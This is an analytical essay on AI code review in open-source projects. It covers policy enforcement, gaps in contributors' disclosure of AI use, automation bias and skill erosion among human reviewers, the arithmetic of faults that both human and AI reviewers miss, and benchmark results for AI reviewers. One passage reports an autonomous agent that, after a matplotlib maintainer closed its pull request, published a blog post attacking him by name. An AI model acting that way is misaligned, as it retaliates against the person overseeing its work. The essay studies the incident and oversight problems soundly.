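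All ten types of countermeasure in the study apply to contributors or their agents. DSPy comes closest to penalizing reviewers, warning that it may permanently ban accounts that submit work from autonomous agents, including reviews. The ban would not apply to a maintainer who personally clicks Approve after reading only an AI's verdict.

Neither Hora and colleagues nor Manita and Amari report a case in which a project disciplined a maintainer for approving a change without reading it, or audited past approvals to find out whether reviewers had read the code. Such cases may exist, because a project might privately settle the matter or withdraw someone's right to merge, and neither study could observe that. But a project would first have to discover that a reviewer hadn't read the code, and its records rarely provide enough evidence.

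A project can close a stranger's poor pull request in seconds, but disciplining a maintainer is harder because the project depends on that person's work and may have nobody to take over.

### How Manita and Amari scored enforcement

In February 2026, an autonomous agent under the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request in matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed it two days later because the project bans agents from interacting with the project directly. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. Manita and Amari use the case to argue that a policy needs clear consequences, and give matplotlib the highest enforcement score of the six organizations they compared.

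Their scale runs from 0 to 5. A policy gets 0 if it doesn't address a subject, 1 if it mentions the subject without a practical provision, and 2 if it only recommends something. A mandatory rule gets 3, or 4 if it explicitly covers autonomous agents, or 5 if it also includes a way to verify or enforce it. For enforcement, matplotlib scored 5 and LLVM 3. SymPy (a mathematics library), the OpenInfra Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation each scored 2, and the Linux Foundation scored 1.

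The scores are ordinal, so they rank the policies but don't measure the distance between them. Manita and Amari nevertheless add the scores from their six categories into a total out of 30, as if each step were worth the same. LLVM leads with 20 points and matplotlib has 18, but a project could gain as many points from better licensing guidance as from a rule that its maintainers enforce.

The researchers also assigned the scores by their own judgment, and they recommend that independent coders repeat the work before anyone treats the scale as stable. This is especially important for SymPy, because Manita helped score its policy after trying to change it. After the agent submitted a pull request there too, Manita proposed adding a restriction on autonomous agents to the policy, but the project closed the proposal without merging it. Manita's involvement doesn't show that the score is wrong,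 but someone without a stake in the dispute should check it.

A more basic limitation is that the scale gives the same credit for detecting violations as for punishing them. Matplotlib threatens to ban offenders and report them to GitHub, but it acts against low-value contributions that its maintainers "believe are AI generated," so they have to recognize these contributions themselves. The score also doesn't measure whether matplotlib checks its own reviewers.

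SymPy's response to the agent also weakens the argument for formal penalties. SymPy scored only 2, and its policy didn't cover autonomous agents, but contributors recognized the account and the project rejected the pull request. The two projects reached the same result with very different scores. Manita and Amari acknowledge that their comparison cannot show that a higher score would have prevented an incident.

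ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, distinguishes a policy statement from a management system in which particular people have documented responsibilities. A comparison of six organizations' policies with the standard found that all six have only the statement. Unless a project assigns the job elsewhere, nobody is responsible for checking that reviewers follow the rules.

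### Whether contributors disclose AI use

Of the policies studied by Hora and colleagues, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. To measure compliance, a researcher would need to know how many contributions involved AI, including those whose contributors did not disclose it.

Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, wrote on a kernel developers' social network that, in the patches he received, people were "clearly not using the Assisted-by tag" and that many seemed unaware of the rules. Another participant pointed out that the tag was optional at the time, so someone who left it out had not necessarily broken a rule.

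The kernel's development tools may have discouraged people from using the new trailer for crediting AI assistants. Participants in the discussion reported that checkpatch, a script that looks for mistakes in patches, treated the trailer as an unrecognized email address, and that b4, a tool for sending patches, also gave a warning. One developer had wanted to credit an AI assistant in earlier patches but did not know how. Corbet's observation is good evidence that the trailers missed a lot of AI use, but it doesn't show how much of that use was deliberately concealed.

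The later figure of about 10% of changes in the 7.3 development cycle has the same problem, because a count of trailers doesn't show how much AI use went undisclosed. The disclosed changes could be most of the AI-assisted ones, if AI helped with 12% of all changes, or only a quarter of them, if it helped with 40%.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined more than 250,000 GitHub repositories and found 1,292 explicit mentions of AI use in 156 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. The study counted voluntary statements in commit messages, code comments and documentation, so its figures are a minimum for AI use in those repositories. They don't measure compliance, because developers who have no duty to disclose AI use break no rule by leaving it out.

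Projects also label AI use differently, which makes automatic counting even harder. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for an Assisted-by trailer and tells contributors not to use Co-authored-by. The Requests library tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags, so a search of commit messages for AI tags would miss anyone who followed its policy.

Contributors may also have good reasons not to disclose AI use. In the discussion with Corbet, one developer predicted that people would disclose less if the trailer made reviewers hostile to their patches. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, try to avoid this by promising no penalty for using AI while rejecting pull requests they suspect of undisclosed use. Contributors benefit from disclosing under that policy only if the maintainers can detect undisclosed use.

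Maintainers disagree about how well they can recognize AI use. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, a blog post about the GCC compiler's rules, describes a maintainer of Linux manual pages who finds AI use easy to recognize in substantial work by newcomers. But maintainers don't know how many cases they miss. A kernel developer in the discussion with Corbet said that if a contributor denies using AI, pressing the accusation can turn into a witch trial.

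Even if everyone followed the disclosure rules, projects would learn little about how reviewers use AI. Hora and colleagues recorded 105 places where policies ask for disclosure. Of these, 68 are pull request descriptions, 28 are commit messages, and the rest are issue descriptions and comments. None is an approval. A reviewer who asks an AI whether to accept an entire change usually doesn't have to disclose it, even though an author who asks an AI to write one function may have to.

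### What changes after a project adopts a policy

In *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026), Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analyzed 385 AI policies and studied the effects of such policies. Rahman, Alam and colleagues report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) that the study found that adopting a policy was associated with more disclosure of AI use, richer interaction during review and differences in code quality. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes the first two results as associations. Hora and colleagues go further, writing that adoption "brings benefits," including more engagement from maintainers.

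An association does not show that the policies caused the changes. None of the three summaries describes a comparison that would rule out other causes, so they do not justify the stronger wording.

The increase in disclosure is consistent with the policies working, but it could also have happened without them. Coding agents were spreading quickly over the same period, and more AI use leads to more mentions of AI even if the share of people who disclose it stays the same. Projects may also adopt a policy just after a wave of bad submissions, when maintainers are already paying closer attention and asking more questions. Reviews would then become more detailed around the time of adoption even if the policy had no effect.

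To separate these explanations, researchers could compare projects that adopted a policy with similar projects that did not, over the same months. The two groups would need to have followed similar trends beforehand. The comparison could still mislead if something else changed in the adopting projects at the same time, such as the arrival of a new maintainer who wrote the policy and also reviewed more carefully.

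If a policy did cause longer discussions, that would be encouraging, because a human reviewer who asks an author to explain a change is probably taking part in the decision. But the human reviewer still may not have judged the code independently, since an AI reviewer can supply the questions as well as the verdict.

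## Why an approval can carry no independent judgment

Research on how people supervise automatic systems in factories and cockpits is decades older than code review by language models. It suggests several reasons why a conscientious maintainer might approve a change without judging it. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, so these explanations are predictions when applied to code review.

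### Too much trust and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the problems people have with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on a system too much, and disuse means neglecting it. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

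Automation bias is a form of misuse that leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not report it, as when a maintainer approves the calendar fix because Copilot flagged no problem with all-day events. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice from the tool, as when a maintainer makes the author delete a correct line that Copilot flagged as a bug.

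Busy maintainers are probably the most at risk of approving code without independent judgment. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, however, reports that participants who searched mammograms with a computer's help relied on it less after a strong warning about its mistakes, though a milder warning made no difference. GitHub's general advice to check Copilot's feedback resembles the milder warning.

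False positives make people more likely to ignore an automated tool. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a security hole, and an AI reviewer flags 18 of them along with 5% of the 980 safe changes. Maintainers then receive 49 false warnings and 18 real ones, and may start dismissing them all. Yet only two of the 933 unflagged changes have a hole, so maintainers also have good reason to feel reassured when the tool flags nothing. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that people often both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much.

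Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers or managers automate a task without considering how well people can do the work that remains. If a project turns on AI reviews and keeps human approval only because its GitHub settings require it, its maintainers have little left to do except click "Approve".

### Losing the skill to supervise

A maintainer has to be good at reading code to catch what an AI reviewer misses. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the skills its supervisors need. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic controller and take over when it fails. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire the knowledge needed to take over only by using it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but Bainbridge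 warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

If the same happens in open source, code review could look healthy for years, because today's maintainers learned by reading code themselves. The loss would appear when contributors who have always had an AI reviewer become maintainers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites some early evidence from randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI impaired code reading and debugging among developers learning a new library. Those developers were not reviewing other people's changes, however.

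Bainbridge also pointed out that companies automate a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the computer. She called this "an impossible task," partly because a person cannot keep up with the computer in real time. A maintainer can check an AI code reviewer more easily, because a pull request can wait and the AI explains its findings, which the maintainer can compare with the code. But when the AI reports no problems, it gives the maintainer no reasoning to check.

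Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by making them record readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are." When a project makes reviewers tick a box marked "I have read this change," they can likely do so without taking in what the change does.

### Looking where the AI pointed

A reviewer may also work hard but look in the wrong places. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty professionals read 60 cases with the tool's marks, and 19 others read the same cases without them. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed 20 of the 30 cancers. When the tool left a cancer case entirely unmarked, readers with the tool correctly called for further tests 21% of the time,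 compared with 46% for readers without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers may explain part of the gap. The gap remained when they excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays (33% against 54%). Ten of the readers with the tool later completed a questionnaire, and five thought its marks had been more useful than in an earlier trial, although the tool had missed many more cancers this time.

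Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. A maintainer could likewise skip a file with no AI comments, or wonder about all-day events and drop the question because Copilot had not raised it. The readers had instructions to examine each X-ray in the usual way before looking at the tool's output, so telling maintainers to read the code first may not be enough.

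If Alberdi and colleagues' explanation is right, AI comments will steer human reviewers toward the kinds of problems the AI finds. This fits a result cited by Kamalı and colleagues, in which code reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

### Assuming someone else has looked

People often try less hard at a task they share with others, which psychologists call social loafing. If a project requires two approvals, each reviewer may expect the other to do the close reading. An AI reviewer adds another apparent reader to every change, and a human reviewer may treat the AI's review as the thorough one.

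Social loafing would weaken a person's review even if the AI had left no comments to draw their attention. It should also respond to a different remedy, which is to name one person who must read a particular file. This makes it harder to assume that somebody else will read it, but doesn't stop that person from looking only at the lines the AI marked.

### Less time for each change

Rahman and colleagues write that AI makes code easier to produce while reviewers' attention remains scarce. *Comprehension Audits* argues that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand.

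Reviewers have less time for each change when the number of changes grows and their total reviewing time doesn't. Suppose five volunteers can each spend four hours a week on reviews, or 20 hours in total. They have 30 minutes per change if there are 40 changes a week, 10 minutes if there are 120, and three minutes if there are 400. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, they can do only 40 a week. With 120 changes, they must postpone the other 80, close them or approve them unread.

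An AI reviewer eases the shortage only if it saves more time than people spend checking its findings. At five minutes per change, checking its findings on 120 changes would take 10 of the volunteers' 20 hours. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Lack of time should be easier to reverse than lack of skill. If maintainers start finding more faults again when submissions fall, they were probably just short of time.

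### Counting the faults that get through

A maintainer who reads changes independently can catch faults that the AI reviewer misses. Suppose, for example, that a project receives 100 faulty changes and its AI reviewer catches 50. If a maintainer also reads every change independently and catches 40% of the remaining 50, 30 faulty changes pass. If the maintainer looks only where the AI pointed, all 50 pass.

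Suppose one maintainer checks each change independently and rejects 20 for faults that the AI missed, while another approves everything the AI passes. Every change that either maintainer approves has the same human approval on record. Only the rejections show the difference between the two, and nobody can see them from a single approval. The project also doesn't know how many faults there were to find.

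If *a* is the share of faults the AI catches and *h* is the share the person catches, the share that both miss is:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

For the first maintainer, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30 of the 100 faulty changes. The formula assumes independence, meaning the person is just as likely to catch a fault the AI missed as one it caught.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show that this assumption can fail even if the two reviewers never see each other's work. In their model, each fault has its own chance of escaping each method of detection. The share that both methods miss is then:

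(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the AI and the person tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses.

Suppose that of 100 faulty changes, 50 contain simple slips, such as failing to handle an empty file, and 50 involve obscure rules in the calendar standard. The AI catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the calendar faults, or 50% overall. The person catches 70% of the slips and 10% of the calendar faults, or 40% overall. On average, both miss 1.5 slips and 40.5 calendar faults, so 42 faulty changes pass, compared with 30 if their misses were unrelated. If the person instead catches 10% of the slips and 70% of the calendar faults, only 18 pass.

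| What the person does after the AI catches 50 of 100 faults | Faulty changes that pass |
|---|---|
| Looks only where the AI pointed | 50 |
| Reads independently but tends to miss the same faults | 42 |
| Reads independently, with misses unrelated to the AI's | 30 |
| Reads independently and is strong where the AI is weak | 18 |

A project should therefore choose human reviewers partly for what they know that the AI doesn't. If the reviewer who struggles with the calendar standard starts catching 90% of slips instead of 70%, the project stops only one more faulty change, because the AI already catches most slips.

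Running the same AI reviewer twice also helps less than it would if the runs were independent. Two independent runs would both miss 25 of the 100 faults. With the success rates above, both runs miss 41, because a calendar fault that escapes the first run will probably escape the second. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating one method can never do better than independence would predict, and does worse whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others.

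Their model still assumes that, for any given fault, one method's result does not influence the other's. This may not hold when a maintainer sees the AI's review first. The original formula becomes exact if *h* is defined as the share of faults the AI missed that the maintainer catches while working with it. If the maintainer looks only where the AI pointed, *h* is zero, however good they are at reviewing alone.

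The example's figures also hold only if the person acts on every real fault the AI reports. If they dismiss a tenth of these as false positives, five more faulty changes pass. The example also counts every fault equally, but Littlewood and colleagues note that a method that finds many small faults may do little to make a program more reliable.

### Who takes the blame

If one of these changes later causes serious harm, the approval identifies someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

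One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the system had too much cooling water, so they shut off pumps that were supplying it. They had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, and the indicator they used instead was misleading. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed. Under United States regulations, the pilot is the "final authority" on operating the aircraft,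 although automation now does much of the flying.

Open-source maintainers can end up in a similar position. Under a policy like Fedora's, they answer for the changes they accept, so when Copilot misses a fault, it is easy to blame them for missing it too. Yet they did not design the AI reviewer, may not know which faults it tends to miss, and cannot control how many changes people submit.

But maintainers have more control than the pilots did. Flight 447 crashed less than five minutes after its sensors froze, whereas a maintainer can leave a change unmerged for a month, refuse it or turn off the AI reviewer. Elish's idea therefore fits best when others have taken these choices away, such as when an employer requires the tool or companies that use the software press for a quick release. A volunteer who could have waited but approved a risky change without reading it deserves some of the blame.

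Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicized accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a counterexample. Its accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A security hole in a popular library would probably follow the pattern Elish expects, since anyone can find out within minutes who approved the change, while finding out why the AI missed the hole may take much longer.

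Elish doesn't object to holding people accountable, and an experiment by Mosier and colleagues suggests that accountability may encourage people to check more carefully. But it cannot give maintainers time or knowledge they lack.

### When relying on the AI is reasonable

Someone who relies on an accurate tool may be making good use of limited time. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the readers in their study may have been rational to treat a lack of marks as reassuring, because the tool marked so many healthy cases that the absence of marks was more informative.

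The same reasoning can apply to code. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, an AI reviewer catches 95% of the faults, and a maintainer would catch 40% of those it misses. The maintainer would find one additional fault in every 500 changes, which would take 250 hours at 30 minutes per change. This would be a poor use of time for spelling corrections in a manual, but might be worthwhile for code that checks passwords. The maintainer also needs to know the AI's accuracy on the type of change in question, since a high average could hide poor results on security.

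People also approved code unread before AI reviewers existed, so an attentive reader is not always the right comparison. If a maintainer would have approved all 100 faulty changes in the earlier example unread, adding the AI cuts the number that pass from 100 to 50. If a maintainer who used to read everything alone, and let 60 through, stopped reading and relied on the AI, the number would still fall to 50. The project would have fewer faults, but it would have nobody who understood the new code. Using both the AI and an attentive maintainer could reduce the number to 30.

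A person who only rejects false alarms is also useful. In the mammography study, the tool marked 73% of the healthy cases, but readers who used it cleared more than 90% of them. A maintainer who rejects false alarms about code saves contributors from trying to fix bugs that don't exist. That maintainer has judged the changes the AI flagged, but may have approved the ones it passed without judging them.

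### How to tell justified reliance from nominal approval

A maintainer is justified in relying on the AI after considering what a change could break and having good evidence that the AI handles such changes well. That maintainer has judged the change, even without reading every line. A maintainer who gives nominal approval would have accepted whatever the AI recommended.

Justified reliance on the tool should look different from nominal approval over many changes. A maintainer whose reliance is justified will read more closely when a change is risky or the tool has a known gap, such as the dependency files that Copilot skips. If the maintainer gives changes to the login code no more attention than typo fixes, the approvals are probably nominal.

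A maintainer who sometimes rejects changes the AI recommended, and can explain why, is evidently judging at least some of them. If the maintainer never disagrees, the record is harder to interpret, because the AI may have been right. The project can check by tracing user-reported bugs to the changes that introduced them. If many of these changes had a favorable AI review and a human approval, and a competent reader could have spotted the faults, the maintainer was relying on the AI too much.

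The project also needs this history of missed faults to justify relying on the AI. A list of bugs the AI found shows that it is useful but doesn't show how many bugs it missed.

The clearest evidence may come when the tool gets worse, for instance after its developer changes the underlying model. Maintainers who track its accuracy should then check more and overrule it more often. If they keep approving at the same speed, they are probably no longer judging either the code changes or the tool.

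## Controlled tests of people and AI reviewers

Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and X-ray clinics. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked for it among developers reviewing code (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024). Their AI reviewer was ChatGPT running GPT-4, so the results are better evidence about people's habits than about current tools.

### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

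The 29 participants had 11 years of programming experience on average, and all but one worked as developers. They reviewed Java or Python programs of up to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic. Most of these made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

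The plan was for each developer to review three programs, one under each condition:

- **No AI review:** the developer started from the code alone.
- **ChatGPT review:** the developer also received a review that ChatGPT had written.
- **Complete review:** the researchers wrote comments on every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developer that the review was automatic.

Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. Some didn't finish all three tasks, so Tufano and colleagues analyzed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

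| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review supplied | – | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Planted problems in the developer's final review (median) | 50% | 50% | About 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
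| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported. Their final reviews were longer and listed more problems than those of developers working alone, but did not include more of the planted problems.

The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people had found without AI averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other findings averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's low-rated comments suggested adding explanations to code that was already clear, while ChatGPT missed a bug that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. The two raters' agreement was modest (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the averages are only a rough ranking.

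Developers who received an AI review also tended to comment on the same lines as one another. Three people who reviewed the Java number converter without AI raised a total of eight problems in places where neither of the others commented. Three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such problems. A second human reviewer may therefore add less than a project expects if both reviewers have seen the same AI review.

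### Distraction or shared blind spots

The fault formula from the theory of combined reviews can be used to estimate how much the developers added. If someone who finds 50% of the problems alone had read the code independently of ChatGPT, they would have found half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, bringing the final review to about 71%. The actual figure was 50%, so if developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings, they found only about one in seven of the problems it missed. This estimate is rough because it combines a mean with a median.

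Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased the developers by drawing their attention to the lines it mentioned. But ChatGPT may have found only the easy problems, which the developers would have found anyway, and missed problems that developers working alone would mostly have missed too. If so, the AI review did no harm. The narrower spread of comments supports the first explanation, but a better test would compare how often developers in each condition found the problems that ChatGPT missed.

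The experiment was also too small to show that ChatGPT's review made no difference. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost the same with or without it, but the standard error they report gives a 95% confidence interval from about half to about twice the odds. They acknowledge that the study may have had too few participants.

Reviews took longer on average with AI, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that AI reviews saved time, but it doesn't establish that they slowed reviewers down.

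### Reliance on a near-perfect tool

The complete review stands in for a future tool that finds every important problem. Developers correctly kept nearly all of its comments. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote a review from scratch. Tufano and colleagues think the developers given the complete review were checking each comment against the code. These developers also looked for other problems and added more than five of their own on average.

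This condition cannot show what people do when a near-perfect tool makes a mistake, because the supplied review caught every planted problem and was intended to report no false ones. A maintainer whose AI reviewer catches 99 of every 100 faults needs to notice the hundredth, perhaps after months in which the tool was always right. Each developer in the experiment saw a complete review only once and had no time to get used to it.

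The setting also differed from open source in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The developers didn't know the programs, whereas a maintainer who has worked on a library for years might catch more of what an AI misses. But the developers had no other changes waiting for review and knew that researchers were recording their work, which may have made them more careful than a tired volunteer. None of them would have to maintain the code or answer for a bad decision.

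Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before looking at the AI review. This would keep the AI's comments from steering the first reading, but it wouldn't save time, and the experiment did not test this approach.

### Later experiments with reviewers

Several later experiments varied who reviewers believed had written the code, instead of giving them an AI's opinion of it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but did not scan them more thoroughly, as measured by how far their eyes jumped between points.

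Most of the reviewers (20 of 32) said the label made no difference to how they judged the code, but as a group they spent longer on it. People's accounts of how they review AI-written code may therefore be unreliable. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time led reviewers to find more faults.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) had each participant rate code from four fictional authors, two of whom disclosed AI help in the commit message. Disclosure did not bias the reviews, but the author's seniority did. This is mildly reassuring for projects that require disclosure, since one kernel developer had worried that a commit trailer disclosing AI use would make reviewers hostile. It also suggests that reviewers may judge an experienced contributor's AI-written code less strictly than a newcomer's.

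Reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing review comments helped 85 participants find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI reviewer's comments may steer attention in the same way, which would be useful if the type of fault they point to also occurs elsewhere in the change.

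Evidence on whether AI shortens code reviews is mixed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomized trials at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened reviews by 5.5%. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer significantly shortened reviews in a trial with more than 200 engineers, run by the tool's own developers. Shorter reviews could mean that the AI saved people work or that they had stopped reading the code, and only a count of missed faults would distinguish the two.

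None of these experiments gave reviewers a wrong AI verdict and measured how many approved the change. The closest evidence is from a study of people writing code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an insecure way to protect data. Participants relied on it too much, and neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the problem. Reviewers might be more skeptical than people trying to finish a program, since their task is to find mistakes, but this is a guess. In October 2026 Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill among people who review AI-written changes.

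### Effects on debugging and code reading

Bainbridge's warning that supervisors lose their skills has better experimental support, at least for people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

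Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than these rounded averages imply. The developers who had used AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

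For code review, the scores by question type are more informative than the total. The gap was largest for debugging, which means finding and explaining an error, and smallest for working out what code does by reading it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups read similar amounts of code, but developers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. If so, people who have mostly worked with AI may understand what a change does but not see why it is wrong. The researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it needs further testing. The paper's abstract lists code reading among the abilities that AI impairs, but the breakdown supports that claim less strongly than the abstract suggests.

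Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two others had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and developers chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn from the start.

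The experiment measured what people failed to learn in about half an hour. It doesn't show that experienced maintainers forget how to debug after years of using an AI reviewer, and Anthropic notes that a quiz taken right afterward may not predict long-term skill.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied people in a position closer to that of a contributor who has to vouch for AI-written code. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used a coding agent that proposed changes for them to accept or reject. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

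The agent had shown these students every change and a summary of its work, which is roughly what a reviewer sees in a pull request. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand the code less. This is an association, and less engaged students may have been more likely to accept edits that way. The students also didn't know they would be asked about the code. A contributor who expects questions from a maintainer, as LLVM's policy allows, might read the code more carefully.

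### AI reviewers on bugs that people confirmed

Whether people need this skill depends partly on how much an AI reviewer can catch alone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on real bugs in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision. The term comes from factories that can run in the dark because nobody works there. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

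The CRBugBench benchmark contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each is based on a past pull request with a bug that people later confirmed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug got into the main code and someone fixed it later, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug.

The AI reviewer receives the proposed change, its description, and a copy of the project as it stood at the time. It can search the project and run code, but has no open internet access, and the researchers don't tell it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first. Three language models then vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 40 reviews. In another sample of 40 tasks, the researchers judged that 37 contained a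 real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The table gives the share of known bugs that six of them reported as their first finding or among their first five.

| Model | Bugs people caught before merge: first / top five | Bugs people found after merge: first / top five | Findings per review: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
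| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% / 79.6% | 36.2% / 64.2% | 5.8 / 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% / 70.0% | 32.0% / 46.6% | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% / 59.1% | 27.0% / 36.4% | 2.1 / 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% / 65.6% | 29.6% / 49.0% | 2.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% / 63.3% | 29.0% / 47.8% | 2.2 / 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.4% / 54.7% | 21.4% / 33.4% | 2.7 / 3.5 |

Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 71.9% of all the bugs in its first five findings. A review cost about $3 and took about 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% five months earlier, so newer models may well do better.

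The strongest argument for using an AI reviewer is the result for bugs found after the merge. Opus 5 reported nearly two thirds of these bugs, which had already passed whatever review the project gave them. But the projects are public, so the later fixes may have been in some models' training data. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from a company's private code, which could not have been in the training data, and performance on these tasks dropped by up to 25.5%. The private projects were far larger, and fewer of their bugs were visible in the changed lines, though this difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the gap.

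The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs that a reader could spot in the changed lines as for bugs that required other knowledge. The mistake about all-day events in the calendar library belongs to the harder group, because nothing in the four new lines shows that the calendar standard treats birthdays differently. Models also did worse on large changes and on changes that fixed an earlier bug. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the problem in only 56.2%.

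Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI together catch 82.1%. The first figure is 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The second is the caught half plus 64.2% of the missed half. Neither figure measures how many bugs a project's own reviewers catch. The second also assumes that people would have found the same bugs after reading the AI's comments, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues puts in doubt.

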